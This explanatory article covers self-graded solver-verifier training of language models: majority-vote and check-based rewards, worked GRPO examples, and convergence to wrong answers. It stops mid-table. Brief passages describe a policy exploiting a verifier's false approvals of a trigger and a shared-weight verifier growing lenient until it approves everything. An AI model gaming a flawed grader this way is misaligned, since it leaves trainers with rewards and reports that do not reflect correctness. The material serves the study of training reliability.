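# Self-confirmation in solver-verifier training: how a model that grades its own answers can reinforce incorrect reasoning

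## Training a model on its own answers and checks

Developers usually train a language model to reason by giving it problems with known answers and rewarding the solutions that reach them. Solver-verifier training doesn't use known answers. The model writes several solutions to a problem and votes on them or checks them itself. Training then raises the probability of the solutions that won the vote or passed the check. The model is the solver when it writes a solution, and the verifier when it judges one or writes the check used to judge it.

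The method treats agreement as evidence of correctness, which it often is. But a model that makes the same mistake as both solver and verifier will accept its own wrong answer, and training will reinforce the mistake. He, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sci-CoE*, which describes a system for training on science questions, that without reference answers the solver may "reinforce incorrect reasoning through self-confirmation". A trainer without an answer key would see the model's answers becoming more consistent but couldn't see that they weren't becoming more correct.

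People accept this risk because answer keys are expensive and sometimes do not exist. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, cite the cost of human labelling and add that reliable labels become harder to get once models reach or pass expert level in a specialised field. In science, an expert has to follow the intermediate logic as well as check the final number. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that new domains may lack both labelled data and a trustworthy outside checker.

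### The training loop

A model might be trained on the problem 17 × 24. The model being trained, called the policy, is a probability distribution over the texts it may write, so eight requests can produce eight different solutions. Each complete solution is called a rollout. Five rollouts might reach the correct answer, 408, while two drop a carry and reach 308, and one computes 17 × 4 as 58 and reaches 398.

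Reinforcement learning uses this group to update the model's weights. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in four steps: sample a group of rollouts, score each one, compare each score with the group, and update the weights. With an answer key, the five correct rollouts score 1 and the other three score 0, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the rollout's advantage, which is +0.77 for a correct rollout and −1.29 for an incorrect one. The update makes each rollout more or less likely in proportion to its advantage. Every step in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the update doesn't single out the step with the missing carry.

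This comparison within the group is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and most work on self-graded training uses. It removes the need for a second network to estimate how well the model will do on each problem. But if all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes this limit as stagnation when the samples are too alike.

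Without an answer key, training can use a majority-vote reward, which gives 1 to each rollout whose final answer is the most frequent in its group and 0 to the others. The winning answer serves as a pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct because the model chose it through its own votes or checks. In the example, 408 gets five of the eight votes, so the rewards are the same as those from the key.

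Instead of voting, the reward can come from a verifier's verdict on each solution. Suppose the verifier catches the dropped carry but misses the error 17 × 4 = 58. It passes six rollouts, so the mean reward becomes 0.75, and the rollout that ends at 398 is reinforced as strongly (+0.58) as the five correct ones. Voting needs short answers that a program can extract and compare, but a verifier can also judge proofs and explanations, where no two rollouts would match word for word.

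### Who plays the verifier

The verifier may be a separate model with its own weights, or a copy of the policy that stays frozen while the policy continues training. One set of weights may also fill both roles, with one prompt for solving and another for checking, so every update changes both the solver and the verifier.

With a fixed outside verifier, the policy can increase its reward only by producing outputs that the verifier already scores highly, as Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Soft-SVeRL*. When the solver and verifier share weights, the reward can also rise because the verifier has become more lenient. In the extreme case it approves nearly everything, which is one form of verifier collapse. Trainers share weights anyway because it saves running a second model and works where no stronger judge is available. A frozen copy of the solver cannot become more lenient,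 but it keeps all the misconceptions the solver had when it was copied.

Actual systems mix these arrangements. In Sci-CoE, one model writes both the solutions and the checks, which are plain-language instructions, and a fixed outside model applies each check to each solution. *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also trains one model to solve and to verify, but it keeps the answer key. In the version that scores every step, a verdict earns +1 if it agrees with the key and −1 if it does not, so the verifier loses reward for passing a wrong solution. Self-confirmation therefore comes from training without an answer key, not from shared weights alone.

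### Earlier work

The parts of this method existed before anyone combined them, and newer models have long surpassed those in the early papers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 models on grade-school word problems and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem and the system returned the top one. The system never used the verifier's scores to reward the solver. The researchers kept the two models separate to stop the solver from overfitting, though they thought a combined model was possible in principle.

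Cobbe and colleagues found that some solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and so were wrongly labelled correct in the training data. They also found that accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions up to about 400, then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the growing chance of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

Voting was also first used to choose an answer. In self-consistency, a technique from Wang and colleagues, a model samples several solutions and returns the most common final answer, without changing its weights. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used the votes to train the model. They paired a solution that reached the most common answer with one that reached the least common, and trained the model to prefer the first. Two rounds of this training raised the accuracy of an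 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 41.2% to 63.9% on the same kind of word problems, without an answer key. A comparable method that used an answer key reached 64.3%. They state that their method assumes a model's mistakes are often random, so wrong solutions seldom reach the same answer.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) then used the vote directly as a reinforcement-learning reward and trained on the test questions with the answers withheld. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Gains of that size explain why so many groups adopted the approach.

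### When the mistake is shared

Self-confirmation begins when the assumption that mistakes are random fails. For example, the equation 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1 has the solution x = 5, but a common slip is to expand −2(x − 3) as −2x − 6 instead of −2x + 6, which gives x = −1. Suppose seven of ten rollouts make this slip, two are correct, and one subtracts 2 from 5 first and gets x = 10/3.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward from key | Advantage | Majority-vote reward | Advantage |
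|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (shared slip) | 7 | 0 | −0.50 | 1 | +0.65 |
| 5 (correct) | 2 | 1 | +2.00 | 0 | −1.53 |
| 10/3 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −1.53 |

Training with the key strongly reinforces the two correct rollouts. If the vote is used instead, training discourages them as strongly as the stray answer and reinforces the slip. This is self-confirmation, in which training strengthens a wrong answer because it wins the model's own vote or passes its own checks. The next group will probably contain more than seven rollouts with the slip. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how such a "false-popular" answer gains votes from round to round.

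A verifier may not break the pattern. When Ma and colleagues prompted existing models to check solutions, the models tended to solve the problem again and compare answers. A model that mishandles the bracket in seven attempts out of ten will often mishandle it again while checking, and so accept x = −1. Substituting −1 into the original equation gives 13 instead of 1, which shows that the answer is wrong. To get checks like this, made from a new angle, Ma and colleagues told models to verify without re-solving.

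Random grading noise is a different and milder problem. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the open model Qwen3 8B on Python exercises and, with a set probability, inverted every test result in a group. With 20% of groups inverted, late validation scores stayed within one percentage point of the clean run, and with 30% within about two, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. Inverting a group turns each advantage A into −A, so with probability p of inversion the average advantage is (1 − 2p)A. At p = 0.2 it keeps its direction and 60% of its size. This averaging works because the experiment draws new noise each time a problem comes up. Plesner and colleagues say they do not model a verifier's persistent blind spots, such as the bracket slip, which recurs every time the problem comes up and always pushes training in the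 same direction.

Rad and colleagues measure the difference with an index, J, which is the share of correct rollouts that earn the reward minus the share of incorrect rollouts that earn it. In their mathematical model of GRPO, any positive J leads to the right answer, and a smaller J only slows learning, while a negative J drives accuracy towards zero. Experiments on Python tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same reversal at J = 0. In the bracket example, the vote rewards neither of the two correct rollouts and seven of the eight incorrect ones, so J is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, close to the minimum of −1.

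The effect of a verifier's errors depends on how reliably they recur as well as on their direction. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports runs in which a verifier wrongly accepted solutions that contained a particular trigger. When the trigger always worked, training collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was long delayed but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the model stopped exploiting the flaw and learned almost normally. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty verifiers, similarly finds across studies that random errors mostly delay learning, while false approvals that the policy can exploit lead to plateaus or collapse. It adds that random errors also lower the final score in a run of fixed length with a penalty that holds the policy near its starting point.

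A model can reinforce its own errors without any deception. A majority vote only counts answers, so there is nobody to deceive, and a verifier that repeats the solver's mistake gives the verdict that follows from its own calculation. Someone who checked the model's reasoning for signs of concealment would find an ordinary wrong derivation.

### Label accuracy and reward accuracy

Label accuracy and reward accuracy measure how closely self-generated rewards match true ones. Label accuracy is the share of problems whose pseudo-label is the true answer. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that receive the same reward they would if graded against the true answer. A trainer can compute both only on problems with known answers. He, Zuo and colleagues define both formally and track them through training.

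Label accuracy and reward accuracy can differ widely. If the pseudo-label is right, every rollout gets the right reward. If it is wrong, rollouts that match it wrongly get 1 and correct rollouts wrongly get 0, but all other wrong answers still correctly get 0. Reward accuracy on such a problem is therefore 1 minus the share of rollouts that match the wrong label minus the share that are correct. For the bracket slip, that is 1 − 0.7 − 0.2, or 10%. If three of the eight wrong rollouts had given the winning answer and the other five had all given different ones, reward accuracy would be 50%, even though the label would still be wrong.

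Zuo and colleagues found an extreme case of scattered wrong answers. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote produced the right label for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of rollouts received the right reward. The base model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions, so most wrong rollouts didn't match the wrong label either and correctly received no reward, which Zuo and colleagues call a "Lucky Hit". They consider the high reward accuracy a main reason their method works on hard problems. That may be true for the run as a whole, but the 92% figure overstates how good the rewards are on mislabelled problems. On those problems, every rollout with a reward of 1 is wrong, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies rare rewards. If one rollout in six matches the wrong label, its advantage is about +2.2. A trainer with some labelled problems should track both label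 accuracy and reward accuracy, and above all whether wrong answers are scattered or shared.

### The choices a trainer faces

The trainer first decides how to turn agreement into reward. A plain majority vote takes the least compute but fails as in the bracket example. An alternative is to generate several checks and reward each solution by the share it passes. If the same weights write or apply the checks, the trainer also needs a way to keep the verifier strict as those weights change. The next decision is which checker to use. A model or program whose errors differ from the solver's may be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that makes the same errors. True labels for even a small part of the problems can tie the rewards back to correctness, and the trainer has to decide how many to buy and whether to use them for the solver or the verifier. The trainer also has to decide how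 large the run should be, what to monitor during it, and when to stop.

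## How majority agreement turns a common error into a certain one

Suppose a policy trains repeatedly on a single problem with a majority-vote reward, so a wrong answer is rewarded each time it wins the vote. The policy starts with a 0.40 probability of giving one particular wrong answer, 0.35 of giving the correct answer, and 0.25 of giving some other wrong answer. Although the correct answer trails by only five percentage points, three updates can drive its probability close to zero.

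### What one update does

He et al., who studied how far training without labels can scale, derive the update from a standard reinforcement learning objective. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty is a weight, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log(new probability / reference probability) over the new policy's rollouts. A larger β penalises the same change in policy more heavily.

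If the reward stays fixed, the best policy has a simple form. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another can't improve the objective. So r − β·log(new probability / old probability), where r is the rollout's reward, must be equal for all rollouts. It follows that each new probability is the old one times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. With a majority-vote reward, r is 1 for rollouts that reach the majority answer and 0 for the rest. The majority answer's probability, p, therefore moves to

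p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Put more simply, a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). With β = 1 the factor is about 2.72, and the example develops like this:

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

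The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the same numbers would describe a successful run if the correct answer had started at 0.40. The shares of the correct answer and the less common wrong answers shrink by the same factor. Their ratio therefore stays at 1.4 to 1 in every row, and training on this problem never favours the correct answer over those wrong ones.

The weight β affects only how fast the wrong answer's probability rises. A full update raises it from 0.40 to just 0.42 with β = 10, but past 0.999 with β = 0.1.

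### Convergence to the first majority answer

He et al. prove that repeated updates of this kind drive p, the probability of the majority answer, to 1, provided that the majority answer never changes and every update raises p by at least some minimum fraction of the full move. Eventually, each update multiplies 1 − p by a roughly constant factor, which for full updates approaches e^(−1/β), or about 0.37 at β = 1. The final policy gives only the answer that won the first vote, but it keeps the different solutions that lead to that answer in their original proportions. A model could therefore still write varied derivations after it had stopped giving any other answer.

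In practice, each update moves the model only part of the way, because a training step usually takes one gradient step on the current votes before sampling new rollouts and voting again. This slows convergence but doesn't change the end point. If each step covered a tenth of the distance, the first would raise the wrong answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.424 instead of 0.644.

The result also depends on the reference policy. In the theorem, each update measures the penalty from the current policy, so the reference moves during training. If the penalty were instead tied to the original model and the same answer kept winning, the best policy would be the one after a single full update, and the wrong answer's probability would stop at 0.64. But this only helps if β is large, since at β = 0.1 it would stop above 0.999. A large β also limits how much the model can gain on problems where its majority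 is right.

He and colleagues checked the convergence on four problems from MATH-500, which contains 500 competition problems. They trained on each problem separately, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer started with between 6.6% and 15.1% of the rollouts, gained at each of the first ten steps, and had between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. On one problem, its share rose from one rollout in 15 at the start to 18% at step 10, 80% at step 20 and 99% at step 50. An answer can therefore win the vote with far less than half of the rollouts, as long as every other answer is rarer. Four problems make a small test, and most training uses far fewer rollouts, so its votes are much less stable.

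In one check, researchers took one majority vote on each of 1,024 problems, then updated the model 1,024 times with those rewards frozen. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1, while accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero.

Training pushes the model towards the leading answer on average, even when the majority can change from one vote to the next. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) calculates the average update over all possible vote outcomes for a problem with two possible answers and three votes. If p is the probability of the correct answer, the average change in its log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The expression is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below. At p = 0.40 it is −0.048. The downward push is strongest near p = 0.21, where it is twice as large, and it fades to −0.010 at p = 0.01. A wrong answer with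 a small lead therefore gains slowly, then quickly, until the policy almost stops changing. The correct answer is then unlikely to recover, because at a probability of 0.01 it wins a vote of three about three times in 10,000.

### When the race is close

With small groups, the answer that wins the vote is often not the model's most likely one. In the opening example with eight rollouts, if the stray answers are too scattered to win, the correct answer wins the first vote about 44% of the time, and in those cases the first update favours it. The theorem's fixed majority describes such a problem poorly, at least at the start.

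Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, work out how often the runner-up ends up winning. In the simplest version of their model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and the runner-up wins with probability

1 − Φ(g / (σ√η))

Here g is the starting gap in log-probability between the two most probable answers, η is the step size, σ measures the noise of the votes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Smaller steps favour the initial leader, because training then averages over more groups before either answer gains a large lead. In one simulated example with groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. In a real network the answers share parameters, so updates to the trailing answers also shift the probabilities of the top two and can make the runner-up the favourite.

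Hwang and colleagues then trained Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with ten options. They counted a question as decided once one option reached a probability of 0.95. The majority answer can change early in training, but in the sets that they kept training for 300 steps, no other option overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions. These questions required only a single-letter answer, and the researchers leave open whether the result holds for long written reasoning.

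Chance early in training can let a correct answer in second place overtake a wrong one in first. For the smallest Qwen model, the most common answer was wrong and the second most common was correct on 113 of the 500 questions. Chance can also make a correct leading answer lose, so a trainer can't gain simply by adding noise. It does help to know which questions are still undecided. Before training, Hwang and colleagues predicted the winning answers more accurately than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. They suggest using such predictions to decide which questions to label.

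### Why more votes do not help

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* explains why collecting more votes only partly fixes an unreliable majority vote. The vote can be wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong, or because the sampled votes happen to favour some other answer. More rollouts make the second problem less likely, but they do not change which answer the model is most likely to give.

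If a problem has two possible answers and the model solves it correctly 40% of the time, a single rollout is wrong with probability 0.60. With three votes, the majority is wrong if at most one of them is correct, which has probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.648. With 33 votes the probability rises to 0.879, and with 101 to about 0.98. The correct answer wins only when it happens to be sampled more often than the wrong one, which becomes less likely as votes are added. On a problem that the model solves 60% of the time, 33 votes cut the risk of a wrong label from 0.40 to 0.121.

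If a problem has two possible answers and the model is correct with probability ρ, a standard bound shows that the majority of m votes differs from the model's most likely answer with probability at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), which falls exponentially as m grows. Averaged over a set of problems, the share of wrong labels therefore approaches the share of problems whose most likely answer is wrong. Extra rollouts can lower or raise the number of wrong labels, and they raise it on the problem that the model solves 40% of the time.

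Most mathematics problems have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can win with far less than half the votes if it is more likely than each rival. *Label-free steering* (2026) gives a similar exponential guarantee for this case, but only if the correct answer is already the most likely one. In the opening example it isn't, so extra votes would make the wrong label more likely to win. Reducing the effect of chance also takes many rollouts when two answers are close in probability. To be 99% sure that an answer with probability 0.40 gets more votes than one with 0.35, a trainer would need roughly 1,600 rollouts per problem.

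Experiments in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* fit this account. On AMC, a set of competition problems, increasing the number of rollouts from 16 to 32 and 64 made both the labels and the accuracy curve steadier. A different run, which trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the AIME 2025 competition problems, collapsed. Almost all its labels were wrong from the start, yet the average share of rollouts that gave the majority answer climbed throughout training until it was close to one. Accuracy fell to zero, but the model had solved only 0.8% of these problems before training, so the rise in agreement is more telling than the drop in accuracy.

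This effect can occur without reinforcement learning. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) describes ordinary fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter vision model on its own majority answers to questions about charts. Where the majority was already wrong, notably on scatter plots, fine-tuning strengthened the model's preference for the wrong answer, although the size of the effect varied between versions of the experiment.

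### Trusting strong majorities more

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* proposes a remedy, PC-Dr.DPO, that addresses only sampling luck. Like the method of Prasad and colleagues, it trains on preference pairs. Each of its pairs contains a solution that reached the voted answer and one that didn't. When the voted answer has a small share of the rollouts, the method gives more weight to pairs that the model already ranks in the desired order. The model has little left to learn from those pairs, so the update for that problem stays small. When the majority is strong, the weights are more even and the update can be larger.

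PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three competing methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. In one of the larger gains, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro mathematics questions from 53.6% to 64.7%, while training with a plain majority vote lowered it to 46.0%. The vote-based weighting accounts for only part of the improvement, because the method also replays earlier solutions and chooses its labels differently. When the strength of the weighting was fixed instead of depending on the vote, the same model scored 3.8 points lower on AMC and 1.0 lower on MATH-500.

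The count of 24 also includes two ties in which every method collapsed. Both were on AIME 2025, with models that had solved less than 1% of the problems before training. The theory predicts this result, since reweighting can't correct a model whose most likely answer is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot generally identify this error without outside supervision. The method treats a wrong answer with 90% of the votes as just as reliable as a correct answer with the same share.

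On average, answers with a higher vote share are more likely to be correct. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with 64 samples per problem from Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, answers with a high share were mostly correct, those with a low share were mostly wrong, and those in between could be either. Discarding problems with weak majorities will therefore usually improve the labels, but problems with strong wrong majorities will remain. *TRUER* (2026) argues that rephrasing the question or asking the model to compare its own solutions may not provide enough evidence to reject a wrong majority if those signals share the model's reasoning errors. It proposes using a separately trained model to correct the rewards.

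### Protection from varied errors

The "Lucky Hit" that Zuo and colleagues describe offers some protection, because even when the label is wrong, every other wrong answer still correctly receives no reward. This helps more when the errors are more varied.

Suppose that in a group of ten rollouts, two give the same wrong answer, one is correct, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The vote makes the repeated wrong answer the label. The two rollouts that gave it are wrongly rewarded, the correct one wrongly gets nothing, and the other seven rightly get nothing, so reward accuracy is 70%. Now suppose nine rollouts give the same wrong answer and the tenth is correct. All ten rewards are wrong, so reward accuracy is zero. The correct rollout is also penalized more heavily, with a GRPO advantage of −3.0 compared with −0.5 in the first group.

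Training tends to make a varied group of rollouts more uniform. When a problem's label is wrong, the only rollouts rewarded correctly are those that give a wrong answer other than the label, and each update makes them rarer. In the opening example, their share, which is also the reward accuracy, falls from 25% to 15%, 7% and then 3%.

Even while the protection lasts, it doesn't favour the correct answer. Denying reward to the stray answers shifts their probability to the wrong majority, and the correct answer loses probability at the same rate as they do. Varied errors help by keeping the majority's lead small. In the varied group, the correct answer needs only two more rollouts to win the next vote, whereas in the uniform group at least five of the nine wrong rollouts would have to change.

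Zuo and colleagues found that the protection lasted well in their run on AIME 2024. Reward accuracy started at 92% and stayed above 75%, even though label accuracy rarely exceeded 50%. These averages include correctly labelled problems, so they understate the decline on mislabelled ones. At the start, when 37% of the labels were correct, about 87% of the rewards on mislabelled problems must have been right. If half the labels are correct and overall reward accuracy is 75%, only 50% of the rewards on mislabelled problems are right.

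They also point out that a weaker model can receive more accurate rewards because its mistakes are more scattered. A model that keeps making the same mistake is much less protected from inaccurate rewards than one that guesses, which should worry anyone training a model whose answers are already consistent.

Even when errors vary, training helps less on hard problems than on easy ones. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and by 17 on the hardest. They attribute the difference to the model's lack of prior knowledge. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that the share of problems where the majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty, so wrong labels may explain part of the gap.

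### Changes on the problem itself and on others

Zuo and colleagues found that after Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had trained on AMC, its average accuracy was more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy. If every problem had simply converged to its first majority answer, the model could not have exceeded that initial accuracy, so some answers must have changed from wrong to right. Lucky early votes could explain some of those changes, and training on other problems could explain others.

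To measure how often training changes a model's answer, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, for 100 rounds with eight rollouts per round. They rewarded solutions to which the model assigned high probability, rather than using a majority vote. Before and after training, they checked the model's answer when it always picked the most probable next token. Training changed whether that answer was correct on only 3 of the 25 problems (12%). Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already had.

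The outcome depended on which rollout earned the highest reward. On the two problems that improved, the model's default answer was wrong at first, but its highest-rewarded rollout was usually correct. On the problem that got worse, the highest-rewarded rollout alternated between correct and wrong. These cases fit the one-problem theory quite well, in which training strengthens whichever answer earns the most reward, and on most problems that is the existing answer. Because the reward was not based on a majority vote, the 12% is not an estimate of how often majority-vote training would change an answer.

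In a second experiment, He and colleagues tested whether strengthening a wrong answer on one problem harms the model on others. They chose six problems on which the highest-rewarded rollout was mostly wrong and again trained the model on each alone. They then tested it on two problems it hadn't trained on, and both went from wrong to right in all six cases. But the same two problems had also improved when the model trained on them directly. They were evidently close to being solved, so almost any training that made the model more decisive may have been enough. The result shows that training on wrong answers can help on other problems, but it doesn't show how often.

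A larger test used an actual majority vote. From a set of about 17,000 problems, He and colleagues selected 32 on which a wrong answer had won more than 40% of 64 votes. During the first steps, one or two of the new votes matched the true answer. After 100 steps none did, and agreement on the 32 wrong answers was still rising. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved, possibly because the model learned something useful that doesn't depend on the particular answers. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the first gains from such training to learning the correct output format.

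The one-problem calculation therefore describes well what happens to a wrong majority when training keeps returning to the same problem, but it is a poor guide to a model's overall accuracy. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that in large batches the effects of wrong labels mostly cancel unless the errors push the shared weights in the same direction. In their majority-vote run, 66 difficult problems held out of training began with a wrong majority, and 13 of them ended with a correct one. They expect the effects not to cancel when a model makes the same mistake on many problems, for example if it mishandles brackets throughout its algebra.

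## Rewarding answers by the share of checks they pass

A majority vote compares only final answers, so it can reward bad reasoning that ends at the right number. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) gives an example from AIME 2024. A woman walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop, and the problem asks for the total time. A model trained on majority votes subtracted the stop where it should have added it, found that the stop lasted −24 minutes, dropped the minus sign and reached the correct total of 204 minutes. A majority vote for 204 would reward this solution in full, even though the solution would fail a check that every duration is positive.

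In relative consensus, the model writes several checks for each question, each from a different angle, and a solution's reward is the share of checks it passes. To earn a high reward, a wrong answer has to pass these checks, not just be common. But if the checks contain the same mistake as the solutions, the wrong answer will pass them too.

### From checks to rewards

Sci-CoE (He et al.) has one model write N solutions and M checks for each science question. The prompt includes suggested types of check, such as reverse calculations, unit checks and boundary tests. A fixed judge, the 235-billion-parameter model Qwen3-235B-A22B, then applies every check to every solution and outputs only "True" or "False". It is instructed to follow the check and not to verify the solution in its own way.

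The verdicts fill an N-by-M table, in which E_ij is 1 if solution i passes check j and 0 if it fails. The reward for solution i is its pass rate, (E_i1 + … + E_iM)/M. Filling the table takes most of the compute. With 16 solutions and 16 checks, as in one of He and colleagues' evaluations, each question takes 256 calls to the judge.

Rewarding the checks is harder, because without an answer key nobody knows which solutions a check should pass. He et al. count a solution as correct if its pass rate is at least 0.8, and as incorrect otherwise. If a check passes every solution counted as correct, its reward is the share of solutions counted as incorrect that it rejects. If it rejects any solution counted as correct, its reward is the negative of that share. In a short first stage on labelled questions, the true answers replace the consensus threshold. The rewards for solutions and checks are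 then used to update the same weights in the same batch.

He and colleagues describe this as replacing absolute correctness with relative consensus. The solver's reward is relative to the checks the model wrote, but the cut-off is fixed at 0.8, even if a question's checks are so lenient that every solution reaches it or so demanding that none does.

### When the checks contain the slip

Suppose the model writes four solutions to the earlier example, 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1. Solutions s1 and s2 make the sign slip and reach x = −1, s3 correctly reaches x = 5, and s4 subtracts 2 from 5 first and reaches x = 10/3. The model also writes five checks, and checks 1 and 4 contain the same sign slip.

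| Check | s1 (wrong) | s2 (wrong) | s3 (correct) | s4 (wrong) | Reward at threshold 0.8 | Reward from key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The expansion reads 5 − 2x − 6 | pass | pass | fail | fail | +1 | −0.33 |
| 2. The bracket goes before terms are combined | pass | pass | pass | fail | +0.5 | +0.33 |
| 3. The answer is a single number | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 | 0 |
| 4. The equation reduces to −2x = 2 | pass | pass | fail | fail | +1 | −0.33 |
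| 5. Substituting x on the left gives 1 | fail | fail | pass | fail | −0.5 | +1 |
| **Pass rate** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | | |

Solutions s1 and s2 reach the threshold and count as correct. Checks 1 and 4 pass both and reject the other two, so they earn the maximum, even though one of the two they reject is the correct solution. Check 5 is the only one that catches the shared slip. It rejects s1, s2 and one of the other two solutions, so it earns −0.5. With an answer key, the same rule would give check 5 the maximum and take reward away from checks 1 and 4.

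Oddly, once a check has failed a solution counted as correct, its penalty grows with the number of other solutions it rejects. If check 5 had wrongly passed s4 as well, its reward would have been 0 instead of −0.5.

For the solutions, rewarding the pass rate works a little better than a majority vote. If training compares rewards within the group, as GRPO does, the mean pass rate is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.82 for s1 and s2, 0 for s3 and −1.63 for s4. A majority vote would give +1 to s1 and s2 and −1 to the other two. The pass rate still reinforces the slip, but s3, the correct solution, avoids a penalty because it gets credit for the checks it passes. Sci-CoE trains with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that usually compares rewards with a learned estimate instead of the group mean, but the order of the rewards would be the same.

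This protection may not last, because the update also changes the checks. Suppose that in the next round the model replaces check 5 with a second version of check 1. Solutions s1 and s2 then pass all five checks, and the pass rate of s3 falls from 0.6 to 0.4, below the new mean of 0.65. Training now discourages the correct solution, even though the solutions and the judge's verdicts on the old checks have not changed.

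### Moving the threshold

A trainer might hope to fix the example with a different threshold. The table below applies the same rule at every possible level.

| Threshold | Solutions counted as correct | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Check 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | none | +0.5 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | s1, s2 | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | +1 | −0.5 |
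| Above 0.2, up to 0.6 | s1, s2, s3 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.2 or lower | all four | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined |

At a threshold of 0.6, the correct solution joins the group that counts as correct. Checks 1 and 4 now lose reward for rejecting it, as they should, but check 5 loses just as much for correctly rejecting s1 and s2. The highest reward goes to check 2, which doesn't distinguish x = −1 from x = 5. At a threshold of 0.2 or lower, no solutions count as incorrect, so the formula's average over them is undefined and the trainer has to choose a value, presumably zero.

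When the threshold is above 0.8, check 5 finally earns the most, but only because no solution counts as correct. Each check then earns the share of solutions it rejects, so one that rejected all four would earn even more. A trainer who chooses a high threshold should probably skip questions where no solution reaches it.

He and colleagues write that a solution's pass rate must exceed the threshold, but their algorithm also accepts a pass rate equal to it. With five checks, pass rates of exactly 0.8 are common, and in this example check 5 gets a reward of +0.75 under the first version and −0.5 under the second. With 16 checks, the two versions give the same result, because no whole number of passes out of 16 gives 0.8 and a solution needs at least 13 either way.

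No pass-rate threshold can accept the correct solution in this table, s3, and reject s1 and s2, which contain the slip, because s1 and s2 have higher pass rates. A cut-off relative to the group, such as the top half of the solutions, would also select s1 and s2.

### How much more checks help

The case for using several checks is that one check's mistakes will average out against the others. He and colleagues give a formula for how well this works. If each of M checks gives the wrong verdict with probability e, and the errors of any two checks have correlation r, the share of wrong verdicts has variance

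e(1 − e)[1 + (M − 1)r] / M

For e = 0.3 and M = 10, the formula gives the variances below. The last two columns show how often a solution reaches the 0.8 threshold if checks are equally error-prone on correct and wrong solutions. The middle row also requires an assumption about how the errors cluster, for which it uses the standard beta-binomial distribution.

| Correlation r | Variance | Standard deviation | Correct solution reaches 0.8 | Wrong solution reaches 0.8 |
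|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.021 | 0.14 | 38% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.116 | 0.34 | 58% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.46 | 70% | 30% |

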